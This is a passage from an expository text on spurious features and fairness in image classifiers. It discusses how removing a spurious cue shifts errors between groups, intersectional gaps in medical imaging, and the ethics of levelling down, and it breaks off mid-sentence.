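The researchers in these experiments knew which links were spurious because they had created them, but hospitals usually do not know. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) compares two datasets in which an attribute is linked to the label. In the first, a model predicts patients' outcomes from brain scans, and age is a genuine risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. In the second, a model predicts biopsy results from pictures of skin lesions, and race is linked to the results only because some groups have less access to a dermatologist.

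The two datasets can have the same statistical pattern, so no one can tell from the data alone which link to remove. As a rough guide, the paper suggests asking whether the link would still exist in an unbiased clinic. Older people would still have a higher risk of Alzheimer's, so removing age would make the predictions worse. If a patient's age is not clear from the scan, giving it to the model as an additional input may even be better. In the dermatology example, the link should disappear once access is equal, so removing race may be appropriate.

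An attribute such as sex can also affect how a disease looks. Breast cancer appears differently in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density, so a model may need information about the patient's sex to interpret the image. The disease may also be harder to detect in one sex, so a difference in accuracy is not by itself evidence that the model is biased.

Many links between disease and attributes such as age are partly causal and partly spurious. Brown and colleagues test whether a model's use of an attribute makes it unfair by training many copies that encode the attribute to different degrees and checking whether fairness changes with the encoding. They did this with 125 copies of a model that detects fluid around the lungs. In the original data, copies that encoded age less were slightly fairer. The researchers then removed some patients so that those with fluid were on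 average 11 years older than those without. Unfairness now depended strongly on how much a copy encoded age, and the copies that encoded it least had about half the disparity, with only slightly lower accuracy.

Across datasets, how well a model encoded age was a poor guide to its fairness. Among copies of the model that encoded age about equally well, performance differed by 47% per decade of age with the altered data, but by only 1.6% with data in which patients with and without fluid were of similar age.

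Among copies of a model that detects an enlarged heart, those that encoded less information about race were fairer and apparently no less accurate. There is also evidence that models encoding less demographic information stay fairer at new hospitals, although researchers disagree about why.

The dermatology model missed acne more often in older people, and removing information about age would probably not have fixed this. The model encoded age strongly, and patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the other patients, which suggests that it used age as a shortcut. But copies of the model that encoded age less were not consistently fairer, so the failure in older patients probably had another cause.

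## How removing one spurious feature can move errors to other groups

Removing a spurious feature also changes a classifier's answers for people whom the feature did not mislead, and the classifier may become less accurate for some of them. The remaining features may be too noisy to replace the removed one, or the removal may damage useful features, as when hiding a patient's sex also hides signs of disease. Both reasons are well known, but Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, constructed a case in which neither applies and accuracy still fell for some groups.

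### What a model assumes about features it has not seen vary

They analyze a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. The genuine features determine the target exactly, with no noise. The spurious feature $s$ is a combination of the genuine features, so it adds no information, and deleting it leaves them intact.

If there are fewer training examples than features, many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent tends to do in such problems.

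Suppose there are two genuine features with true weights 2 and 2, and that $s$ depends on them through a number $\alpha$:

$$y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 \qquad\qquad s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$$

The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Without $s$, the smallest weights that fit this example are 2 for $z_1$ and 0 for $z_2$, with a sum of squares of 4. If $s$ is available, the model can put a weight of 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$, which fits equally well and has a sum of squares of only 2. Its prediction is then

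$$\hat{y} = z_1 + s = z_1 + (z_1 + \alpha z_2) = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2$$

Neither model's training data has any variation in $z_2$, so its weight can't be learned. The model without $s$ gives it a weight of 0, and the model with $s$ in effect gives it a weight of $\alpha$. The true weight is 2, so removing $s$ raises the error when $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4, because $\alpha$ is then closer to 2 than 0 is. If $\alpha$ is 2, the model with $s$ is exactly right. If $\alpha$ is negative or greater than 4, removing $s$ lowers the error.

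With a third feature, removing $s$ can help one group and hurt another. Let all three true weights be 2, let $s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$, and let the only training example have $z_1 = 1$ and zeros elsewhere. The model with $s$ in effect gives the second feature a weight of 2, which is correct, and the third a weight of −2, which is farther from the true weight than 0 is.

| Person's features | True value | Prediction with $s$ | Prediction without $s$ |
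|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 2 |

People who differ from the training example in the second feature lose by the removal, and people who differ in the third feature gain. (One sentence in the paper, repeated in a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab, has the two groups the wrong way round, but the paper's own weights give the results in the table.)

In general, let $\theta_U$ be the part of the true weights that concerns directions in which the training data do not vary, and $\beta_U$ the same part of the weights that make up $s$. If the model gives $s$ a weight of $w$, the average squared errors in a group $g$ are

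$$\text{without } s: \; \mathbb{E}_g\big[(\theta_U \cdot z)^2\big] \qquad\qquad \text{with } s: \; \mathbb{E}_g\big[\big((\theta_U - w\beta_U) \cdot z\big)^2\big]$$

Which of these is smaller depends on how the group's members vary in the unseen directions. Khani and Liang prove that no simpler check is enough. Removal can raise the error even if the target and the spurious feature depend on entirely separate genuine features, or if they are statistically independent in the data, which is what reweighting and resampling try to achieve.

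### Lipstick and earrings

To see whether something similar happens outside linear models, Khani and Liang trained a small two-layer network with 128 hidden units to tell whether a person in a CelebA photograph was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was whether the person wore earrings. People with earrings were almost five times as likely to wear lipstick as not to. The network received the pixels and, as a separate input, a yes-or-no value for earrings. Khani and Liang trained it on 1,000 labelled photographs and averaged the results over 50 runs.

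| People wearing | Share of test set | Accuracy with earrings input (%) | Without it (%) | Without it, after self-training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |

Removing the input raised accuracy in the worst cell by almost 26 points and lowered average accuracy by only one, which would count as a success on a robustness benchmark. But that one-point drop is the net result of two larger changes. Among 10,000 people, the network made about 250 fewer errors on those who wore only one of the two items and about 350 more on everyone else.

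Khani and Liang's four cells group people by what they wore, not by protected characteristics, so the results don't show whether women or men lost more accuracy. The removal was also incomplete, because the earrings were still visible in the photographs. The experiment changed only whether the network received a separate input indicating them.

The network was trained on 1,000 photographs of many thousands of pixels each, which is the situation the theory describes. More data should leave fewer unseen directions, and so fewer guesses for the spurious feature to influence. Khani and Liang tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, where the network had to read the left digit and the right one usually matched it. With more training examples, the models with and without the spurious feature became closer in accuracy. They did not repeat this test on CelebA, but the large shifts in the table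 probably overstate the effect of removing the feature when training on the full set of more than 160,000 photographs.

Self-training recovered most of the lost average accuracy. The network with the earrings input first labelled 50,000 unlabelled photographs. A new network without that input then learned from these and the original 1,000 labelled photographs. In the linear theory, the new model makes the same predictions as the old one without using $s$. In practice, the new network regained 0.7 of the lost percentage point, mostly among people wearing neither item, and kept nearly all the gains for people wearing only earrings. Accuracy for people wearing both recovered by about one of the 11 points lost.

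### When there are several spurious features

Photographs usually contain more than one misleading cue. If a developer removes one, the model may give more weight to another.

The linear model shows why. Suppose the true weights are again 2, 2 and 2, and there are two spurious features, $s_1 = z_1 - 3z_2$ and $s_2 = z_1 - 3z_3$. In the only training example, $z_1$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are all 1 and the target is 2. The smallest weights that fit this example are two thirds on each of the three. If the developer deletes $s_2$, the weights on $z_1$ and $s_1$ rise to 1. The model's effective weight on $z_2$ then goes from −2 to −3, further from the true value of 2, while its effective weight on $z_3$ improves from −2 to 0. Errors therefore grow for people who vary in $z_2$, whom the model already served badly.

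The effect was small on CelebA. Khani and Liang compared a network that received both hair colour and earrings as extra inputs with one that received only earrings. Without hair colour, accuracy for people wearing only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. Giving the network the wrong value for earrings lowered overall accuracy by 16.8 points without hair colour and by 15.4 points with it.

#### The Whac-A-Mole experiments

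Li, Evtimov and colleagues found much larger effects in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). Each image in their UrbanCars dataset shows a car, a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The classifier must recognise whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training data, the background and the object each match the car type 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of images.

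The table gives accuracy on test images grouped by which cue is misleading, calculated from the gaps Li and colleagues report. The second column lists the cues the training method had labels for.

| Method | Labels | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| GroupDRO | Background | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
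| GroupDRO | Object | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| GroupDRO | Both | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Subsetting | Object | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | None | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 |

When given only background labels, GroupDRO improved accuracy on images where the background was misleading but lowered it by 17 points on images where the object was misleading. A developer who looked only at the column with the worst results would have seen an 11-point improvement.

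Subsetting with object labels caused the largest increase, making the gap for misleading backgrounds 3.9 times as large as under standard training. Some of that increase may come from a shortage of data, since balancing the objects this way discards about 90% of the images. DFR widened the gap for the unlabelled cue by just over 20%.

Methods without labels had the same problem. JTT, for example, relies on a first model's errors, and no single stopping point for that model revealed both the background and the object problems. After one pass through the UrbanCars data, a network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. Its errors therefore mostly revealed the background cue, and JTT narrowed the gap for backgrounds but widened the one for objects. After two passes, the network used both cues about equally, and JTT narrowed the gap for objects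 but widened the one for backgrounds.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Swapping backgrounds during training made a network less dependent on backgrounds, but a watermark then raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points, up from 30. This is weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a six-point difference amounts to three images.

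#### Losing a cue that happened to help

A gap can also widen even if the classifier doesn't rely more on the other cue than before. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains this with a model in which every feature has a fixed strength. Suppose the shape of the car has a strength of 2, the background 4 and the object 3. Each feature adds its strength to the total if it points to the right answer and subtracts it if it points to the wrong one. The classifier is right if the total is positive.

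| Image | Nothing removed | Object removed | Both cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues match the car | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Only background misleads | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Only object misleads | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Both mislead | −5 | −2 | 2 |

In images where only the background is misleading, the object and the car's shape both point to the correct class, and together they outweigh the background. Once the classifier stops using the object, the background outweighs the shape and the classifier gets these images wrong, although the background's influence hasn't changed. Alavi calls this a loss of accidental support.

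In this model, removing another cue can never reduce the lowest total. Worst-group accuracy therefore never falls, even when some groups go from being classified correctly to being classified incorrectly, so it is the wrong measure for detecting this problem. This also explains the UrbanCars results, where the column for two misleading cues improved in every row. We cannot tell from Li and colleagues' accuracy gaps whether a network gave the second cue more weight or only lost the support of the first, and both may have happened.

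Alavi's experiments mostly agree with the theory. One used Waterbirds-style photographs with a watermark as a second cue. Making the network ignore the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Making it ignore the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. In an artificial task with eight cues, removing four lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only the remaining four were misleading. The theory was less exact in a task with weak genuine features, where removing a cue also lowered accuracy on images in which no remaining cue was misleading, because the network had relied on the removed cue to classify some of them correctly.

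#### What later methods achieve

The obvious remedy is to deal with all the cues at once. Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered image (such as a swapped background or a swapped object) and another classifier that sets each layer's weight. It reduced all three UrbanCars gaps to below six points. It doesn't need labels for individual images, but the developer has to know which kinds of cue to alter.

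Alavi's method, PEEL, tries to find the spurious cues. It applies candidate alterations to images, measures how much each changes the network's output, checks a sample to confirm that the true label hasn't changed, and retrains on the altered images. On UrbanCars, its accuracy in the worst cell was 94.1%, compared with 20.0% for standard training and 86.9% for DFR with labels for both cues. PEEL could choose from exact alterations because UrbanCars images are assembled from separate parts.

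When an image generator made the edits, the UrbanCars score was 72.0%. On CelebA, where the cue is a person's sex, the method did slightly worse than standard training (42.8% against 44.8%). In one of three runs it identified sex as the cue, but the edit that would have changed sex failed the method's check, and the method kept an edit involving beards. In the other two runs it kept no edits. The methods that best avoid moving errors to other groups therefore depend on swapping one part of a picture for another, which is rarely possible with protected attributes.

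Developers also cannot correct for cues they have not thought of. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the usual tests show only that a model avoids known cues. *MiMu* (2025), which presents another method for handling several shortcuts, says the effects of their interaction are unknown.

### Protected attributes that nobody targeted

If this also happened with protected attributes, narrowing the gap between men and women could widen the gap between older and younger patients. The evidence from medical images is more reassuring than the evidence from UrbanCars.

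*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (May 2026) measured gaps in error rates by age, race and sex on 3,300 retinal scans of people with and without glaucoma and on 82,282 chest X-rays. Its score is the average of how far the lowest group's true-positive rate falls below the highest group's and the same shortfall for false-positive rates, so 0 means equal rates across groups. FairBatch, one of the methods it compared, changes how often groups appear in each training step.

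| Method | Retina: age | Retina: race | Retina: sex | X-ray: age | X-ray: race | X-ray: sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.402 | 0.398 | 0.261 | 0.335 | 0.316 | 0.112 |
| FairBatch | 0.418 | 0.320 | 0.253 | 0.239 | 0.254 | 0.093 |
| GroupDRO | 0.345 | 0.352 | 0.271 | 0.201 | 0.226 | 0.062 |
| JTT | 0.314 | 0.335 | 0.171 | 0.192 | 0.220 | 0.055 |
| New method | 0.269 | 0.249 | 0.161 | 0.153 | 0.174 | 0.054 |

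On the retinal scans, FairBatch narrowed the race gap while the age gap grew slightly, and GroupDRO did the same with sex. Both increases are within the margin of error. On the X-rays, every method narrowed all three gaps. JTT is the most informative case because it narrowed every gap on both datasets without using demographic labels, though its AUC fell by 0.061 on the retinal scans and 0.015 on the X-rays.

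These gaps may have partly shared a cause, such as a tendency to miss faint signs of disease, which could explain why one correction reduced them all. The UrbanCars cues, by contrast, were independent by design. Developers cannot know in advance which situation a hospital's data resemble, so they have to measure the attributes that the correction did not target.

The new method covers groups defined by age, race and sex at once. At each training step, it selects the group whose sick members get the lowest scores and the group whose healthy members get the highest. It then adds a penalty for ranking these patients wrongly. The method had the smallest average gap on both datasets and lowered AUC by less than 0.01.

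### Intersections

A classifier can treat women and men equally, and Black and white patients equally, and still fail older Black women. Suppose a hospital has the same number of sick women in each of four groups, and a correction changes the share that its classifier detects:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Older Black women | 70% | 60% |
| Younger Black women | 70% | 90% |
| Older white women | 80% | 90% |
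| Younger white women | 80% | 60% |

Before the correction, the classifier detected disease in 70% of the sick Black women and 80% of the sick white women. Now it detects disease in 75% of the sick women in each racial group and each age group. An audit that checked race and age separately would find no gap, even though the classifier now misses 40% of the sick older Black women, up from 30%.

In *On Fairness of Medical Image Classification with Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and measured the largest difference between any two groups in true-positive or true-negative rate. With standard training, this gap was 5.5 points by race, 14.2 by sex and 3.8 by age, but 22.4 points across the eight groups formed by combining the three attributes.

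Some of that increase would be expected even if no combination of traits carried a special disadvantage. Modest gaps can add up when traits combine, and the largest difference among eight groups tends to exceed the difference between two because with more groups, it is more likely that one scores high or low by luck. Deng and colleagues also selected patients so that the disease was more common in some groups than in others, which exaggerated the gaps. They divided patients only into white and non-white, so even this study has no figure for older Black women.

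Deng and colleagues gave GroupDRO all eight combinations of the three attributes as its groups. The gap across combinations fell from 22.4 to 18.7 points, and the gap between men and women fell from 14.2 to 10.5. The age gap rose from 3.8 to 5.1 points, an increase about as large as the variation between runs. Adversarial training reduced the gap across combinations to 13.0 points, and their own method, which keeps the features used for diagnosis separate from those that reveal any of the three attributes, reduced it to 10.7. Both methods also narrowed the gap for each attribute on its own.

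#### How often a gain hides a loss

No large study seems to have counted how often these hidden losses occur in image classifiers. The closest count comes from tabular data. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) used American census records to predict outcomes such as income and employment. In 69.9% of the cases where a fairness method narrowed the gap by race or by sex by at least one point, results for the combinations of race and sex got worse, meaning that the largest gap grew by at least a point or accuracy in the worst combination fell by at least half a point.

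Chance accounts for much of this pattern. When Tomar compared pairs of standard models that differed only in their random seed and the records sampled, it also appeared in 55.0% of cases. Nearly all the excess over that rate came from one method, which sets a separate threshold for each group and lowered accuracy for almost everyone. Without that method the rate was 46.9%, below the 55.0% expected by chance. So on these data the other methods did not hide losses more often than rerunning a standard model would.

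A smaller difference from reruns remained. In 73.4% of the cases where the threshold method hid a loss, the worst-off combination was different from the one under standard training, compared with 58.4% for reruns alone. Worst-group accuracy can therefore stay the same even when different people have become the worst off.

Many organisations don't know the race or sex of everyone they assess. Tomar simulated this by hiding some of the labels during training. Hiding labels changed which method an audit would recommend in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with complete labels changed it in 53.8%. Tomar still used the full labels to measure the results. Without them, an auditor could not have found out whether any group was worse off, just as a developer with labels only for backgrounds could not have seen that results got worse on UrbanCars images with a misleading object.

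Small groups can go unmeasured even when the labels exist. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools to report results for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, but Tomar notes that its rules let auditors leave out categories with less than 2% of the data.

### When a loss of accuracy is unjust

In the lipstick experiment, removing the spurious feature lowered accuracy by 11 points for people who wore both lipstick and earrings. This loss hardly seems unjust. When Khani and Liang gave the original network the wrong value for earrings, its accuracy for these people dropped from 95.0% to 76.4%, so much of their advantage came from fitting the stereotype. The same stereotype led the network to misclassify two thirds of the people who wore only earrings. After the removal, the network was still much more accurate for people who wore both than for people who wore only earrings.

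For example, a classifier that recognises a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it does very well on patients who have already been treated. If it stops using the drain and misses some of these patients, they lose little, while untreated patients may gain a great deal. The no-harm criterion would still count the treated patients' loss as harm, because it depends only on whether a group's error has risen.

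But a patient whose pneumonia now goes undetected is still harmed, even if the earlier, correct result relied on a metal token in the X-ray, because patients have a claim to a diagnosis. If removing the token shifts missed cases to older women, and the classifier was already missing more disease in them than in others, the correction worsens an existing disadvantage. That is unjust even if average performance improves and no one intended the harm.

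It also matters whether the developer could have avoided the loss. Khani and Liang's self-training needed only unlabelled photographs, and it restored most of the lost average accuracy while keeping the gains of the worst-served cell. A correction that only moves errors to another group is hard to defend when a remedy like that is available, or when a hospital could collect more images of the group that would otherwise lose accuracy.

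Sometimes the same group both gains and loses. In another of Khani and Liang's experiments, a text model learned to detect toxic comments, with identity words such as "gay" or "Chinese" as the spurious features. Hiding these words raised accuracy by 19 points on harmless comments containing "gay" and lowered it by 40 points on toxic ones. Gay people could write about themselves with less risk of being flagged, but more of the abuse aimed at them would get through. A platform that automatically deletes flagged comments might reasonably accept that trade-off, while one that uses the flags to protect users from harassment might not. The real loss is smaller than 40 points, because the annotators had labelled some comments toxic merely for calling a user gay.

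## When gaps shrink because every group is served worse

A gap between groups can shrink without any group gaining, whereas moving errors from one group to another helps at least one of them. Suppose a classifier detects a disease in 90% of the sick people in one group and 70% of those in another, and a developer replaces a random half of its predictions with coin tosses. It then detects the disease in 70% and 60%, which halves the gap but misses more sick people in both groups. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (Ferrante and Echeveste, 2024) uses coin tosses like this to show that a smaller gap doesn't make a classifier better.

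Philosophers call it levelling down when someone achieves equality by making better-off people worse off without helping the worst-off. The coin tosses go further and harm even the worst-served group. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found that many fairness methods for image classifiers also do this, and offered an explanation.

### Why equal errors on the training images prove little

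Many fairness methods require a model to have equal error rates across groups on its training data. This can work for simple models, which make plenty of training errors for the method to rebalance. But a large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, even when the labels are random. Its training error is then close to zero in every group, so it already meets the requirement.

The network still makes errors on new images. Zietlow and colleagues divide the expected error on an image into noise, bias and variance. Noise is how often the image's label differs from the best possible answer, for instance because people disagree about what the picture shows. Bias and variance are defined by imagining the same kind of network trained many times, each time on a fresh sample of data. Bias is the error in the answer these networks give most often, and here has nothing to do with prejudice.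 Variance is how often a single network departs from that answer.

Let $N_a$, $B_a$ and $V_a$ be the contributions of noise, bias and variance to the average error in group $a$. The gap between two groups is then

$$\left| (N_0 + B_0 + V_0) - (N_1 + B_1 + V_1) \right|$$

In a simple model, noise and bias dominate, and the developer can estimate both from the training errors. Zietlow and colleagues argue that both disappear in a large network. Most image datasets record only one label per picture, which leaves no disagreement to count as noise, and the network is flexible enough to represent the right answer for every image. This leaves

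$$\text{gap} \approx \left| V_0 - V_1 \right|$$

If a network makes no errors on its training images but misclassifies 6% of new pictures of women and 12% of new pictures of men, a developer can find the six-point gap only by testing on images held out from training. Closing the gap without making the network less accurate for women requires helping it generalise better to men.

The advice to use held-out images is sound, but the claim about bias goes too far, because a network that could represent the right answers may still not learn them. For instance, the networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained with the standard method misclassified most of the blond men in the CelebA test set. If retrained networks do about as badly, the answer most of them give for each man must be wrong for some of these men, because otherwise the average accuracy would be at least 50%. Networks that learn the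 same shortcut make the same errors each time, which is bias in the technical sense. More images with the same spurious correlation may not remove it.

### How a useless classifier satisfies equalized odds

If these methods cannot work as intended, it may seem odd that they improve fairness scores at all. The reason is that equalized odds compares the groups only with each other. A classifier that ignores the image and predicts "positive" with probability $p$ has

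$$\Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a\} = p \quad \text{for every } y \text{ and } a$$

A classifier that ignores the image and answers yes with probability $p$ satisfies equalized odds exactly, even when $p$ is 0 or 1 and everyone gets the same answer. If random guesses replace a share $q$ of a classifier's predictions, each gap in error rates between groups shrinks to $1-q$ times its original size. A method can therefore improve its fairness score just by making the network less accurate. Zietlow and colleagues conjecture that fairness penalties do this by adding noise to training, and that unsuitable synthetic images can have the same effect.

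### Existing methods on CelebA

Zietlow and colleagues compared each of seven existing methods with standard training in the same set-up on CelebA. The networks had to recognise 13 attributes, such as eyeglasses, smiling and blond hair, and the groups were men and women. The table gives averages over the 13 attributes, before and after each method.

| Method | Accuracy, worse-served group | True-positive rate, worse-served group | True-positive rate, better-served group | Gap in true-positive rates |
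|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 89.5 → 89.1 | 57.1 → 59.7 | 72.3 → 67.4 | 15.2 → 7.7 |
| Separate classifier for each sex | 89.5 → 88.9 | 57.1 → 66.1 | 72.3 → 75.6 | 15.2 → 9.6 |
| Learning sex, then discounting it | 89.5 → 89.4 | 57.1 → 55.1 | 72.3 → 70.1 | 15.2 → 15.1 |
| Adversarial training | 89.5 → 88.1 | 57.1 → 40.7 | 72.3 → 59.6 | 15.2 → 18.9 |
| Synthetic images | 90.1 → 89.9 | 61.3 → 61.3 | 73.9 → 70.4 | 12.5 → 9.1 |
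| Penalty on the gap | 90.1 → 87.9 | 61.3 → 52.3 | 73.9 → 56.1 | 12.5 → 3.8 |
| FairMixup | 91.4 → 86.4 | 72.9 → 44.3 | 80.9 → 47.9 | 8.0 → 3.6 |

Every method lowered accuracy for the worse-served group, by between 0.1 and 5.1 points. The better-served group also lost accuracy with all but one method, which hardly changed its accuracy. The penalty and FairMixup had the smallest final gaps because they missed far more of the attributes in both sexes. Reporting only average accuracy and the gap would have made this look like a reasonable trade-off.

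The results for true-positive rates are more mixed. Reweighting raised the rate for the worse-served group, and giving each sex its own classifier on top of a shared network raised it for both sexes. Accuracy fell in these cases because false positives increased. If missing an attribute were much worse than wrongly reporting one, the separate classifiers would be an improvement for everyone. Adversarial training made the classifier less accurate and widened the gap.

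### Adding images of the worse-served group

If poor generalisation causes the gap, a network should do better when trained on more varied pictures of the group it serves worst. Zietlow and colleagues generated such pictures using a method called g-SMOTE. An image generator converts each photograph into a list of numbers. The program picks a photograph and a few similar ones with the same label, mixes their lists in random proportions, and turns the result into a picture of a new face with that label. After each training step, the adaptive version checks which group does worst on held-out images and adds new faces from that group.

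g-SMOTE was the only method in the comparison to raise accuracy for the worse-served sex, from 90.1% to 90.4%. But that group's true-positive rate fell from 61.3% to 59.8%, and the gap in true-positive rates grew from 12.5 to 14.3 points, so the classifier became less fair by the standard of equal opportunity.

The results were better when the groups were the four cells formed by sex and the target attribute. With 160,000 training images and 32 attributes, the adaptive version of g-SMOTE raised accuracy in the worst cell from 61.7% to 68.1% and cut the gap in true-positive rates from 22.0 to 12.3 points. Average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%, so the classifiers still became less accurate for some people. Without the adaptive step, g-SMOTE changed almost nothing here.

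Generic alterations of the training images helped the worse-served sex more than the new faces did. RandAugment raised that group's accuracy by 1.0 point over training without any alterations, g-SMOTE raised it by 0.5, and the two together raised it by 1.2. This fits the later benchmark by Tan and colleagues, in which RandAugment helped both groups on all seven datasets, even though the most common result overall was harm to both groups.

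### Chest X-rays

In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on almost 600,000 X-rays from Boston and Stanford. They trained networks to recognise a collapsed lung, a fracture or the absence of any disease. They compared standard training with nine other methods and measured the results by race, sex and age.

For three of the methods that penalise departures from equalized odds, the researchers gradually increased the penalty's weight. With a large enough weight, the gaps between ethnic groups disappeared, but AUC dropped sharply and calibration got worse. No group benefited overall at any weight, because whenever a group's true-positive rate rose, its false-positive rate rose too.

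Other methods, including GroupDRO and JTT, are designed to help the worst-served group. None did significantly better for that group than training the network on an equal number of images from each group.

Zhang and colleagues also found a problem with the labels, which a program had assigned by reading radiologists' reports. A radiologist checked 1,200 reports that the program had marked as showing no disease and agreed with only 64.1% of these labels. Agreement was lowest for patients over 80, for whom the networks also performed worst. Part of the age gap may therefore come from wrong labels. Most datasets record only one label per image, which hides this kind of noise.

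The X-ray networks had probably not memorised their training data, because the researchers stopped training once results on held-out images no longer improved, so memorisation cannot fully explain levelling down. Tomar describes a more general cause, which applies when a developer adjusts only the thresholds of a finished model. Suppose that, with 10% false positives in each group, a classifier detects 90% of sick men and 70% of sick women. No threshold gives women a 90% detection rate with so few false positives. To satisfy equalized odds, the developer has to give men a pair of rates that is also possible for women, and every such pair is worse than what men could have had. This helps explain why the threshold method lowered accuracy for almost everyone in Tomar's census data.

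### Later results on medical images

In more recent studies, the outcome varies between methods. *Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six approaches on X-rays with 15 possible findings. The approaches did not differ significantly in how much AUC varied between groups, but they did in AUC for the worst-served group. One version of a tool for hiding patients' attributes had the lowest AUC for that group, so it harmed the group without making the results more equal.

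*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports a better outcome for women with fluid around the lungs. After debiasing, the share of missed cases fell from 15.9% to 14.9% for white women and from 15.4% to 14.3% for Black women. It rose from 13.6% to 13.9% for Asian women, whom the model had served best. The gap more than halved, mainly because the worse-served groups gained. However, this is a single example, and the miss rates do not fit the paper's statement that its thresholds kept detection above 95%. The paper also gives the gap in false-positive rates but not the rates themselves, so the improvement may have required more false alarms.

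Parikh and colleagues also narrowed the gap between men and women on X-rays while AUC fell by only about 0.01. Levelling down is therefore a common risk of these methods, but they don't always cause it.

### The case against levelling down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that levelling down is usually wrong. In its hypothetical example, a system that predicts lung cancer misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The hospital can lower the threshold for labelling Black patients "high risk", which finds more of their cancers but causes more false alarms. A gap may remain when the false alarms become unacceptable. The hospital could still close it by levelling down, moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". More white patients would then have undetected cancer, and no Black patient would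 be better off.

Developers rarely make a classifier worse for a group on purpose. Many different classifiers satisfy a given parity measure, and a developer normally picks the most accurate one. The way to equalise the rates that loses the least accuracy is to change the predictions the classifier is least sure of, from negative to positive in one group and from positive to negative in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern with two widely used fairness toolkits on tabular data. The worse-off group did gain, unlike in most of the CelebA experiments. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to the part of the other group's loss that was not needed for this gain.

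The argument against levelling down rests partly on the idea that an outcome can only be better if it is better for someone. A correct diagnosis is valuable in itself, and giving one to a white patient does not normally take one away from a Black patient. Levelling down can also express contempt. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. Black and white residents then had equal access to pools, but the city had shown that it preferred having no pools to having shared ones. Levelling down may also lead hospital staff to think they have solved the problem and stop looking for better data or improving access to care.

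This argument has only limited support in law. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure of the pools in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), and American courts have repeatedly accepted levelling down as a remedy for unequal treatment. In Britain, the House of Lords ruled against the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects in 2004, partly because it did not apply to British suspects, and the government responded with powers that covered both. EU law, which puts more weight on people's actual opportunities, is less clear.

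Legal settlements can create the same problem. Meta agreed to deliver adverts more evenly across groups, but *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) points out that the company can meet the targets by showing fewer people adverts for opportunities. In tests with real adverts, Meta's system raised advertisers' costs and showed their adverts to fewer people.

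### Replies

One reply is that equality matters in itself. Strict egalitarians hold that a world where everyone is equally badly off is better in at least one respect than a world where some are better off than others. This makes levelling down coherent, but most egalitarians also care about welfare. They can agree that something is gained when two groups have equal rates of missed cancer and still think the additional missed cancers matter far more.

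Levelling down can also be a means to a fairer arrangement. Benton County in Oregon once stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the dispute over same-sex marriage was settled, and many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. Similarly, developers could withhold a model's full accuracy from the group it serves best, to give its owner a reason to improve it for everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such a strategy can be justified. But it needs a plan for what happens next, which adding a fairness penalty to a training program does not provide.

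A third reply is that a lower rate of positive predictions is not always a loss. If a face-recognition system used by the police wrongly flags innocent Black people more often than innocent white people, flagging fewer Black people leaves them better off. Raising the rate for white people to match would be levelling down, even though they would receive more positive predictions. Mittelstadt and colleagues make a similar distinction when they recommend comparing missed cases in cancer screening but wrongful matches in police searches. This distinction also limits what the CelebA results can show, because failing to detect a hat in a photo harms nobody.

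### Requiring a minimum rate

Instead of equal rates, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum rate for every group. For a disease, this could be

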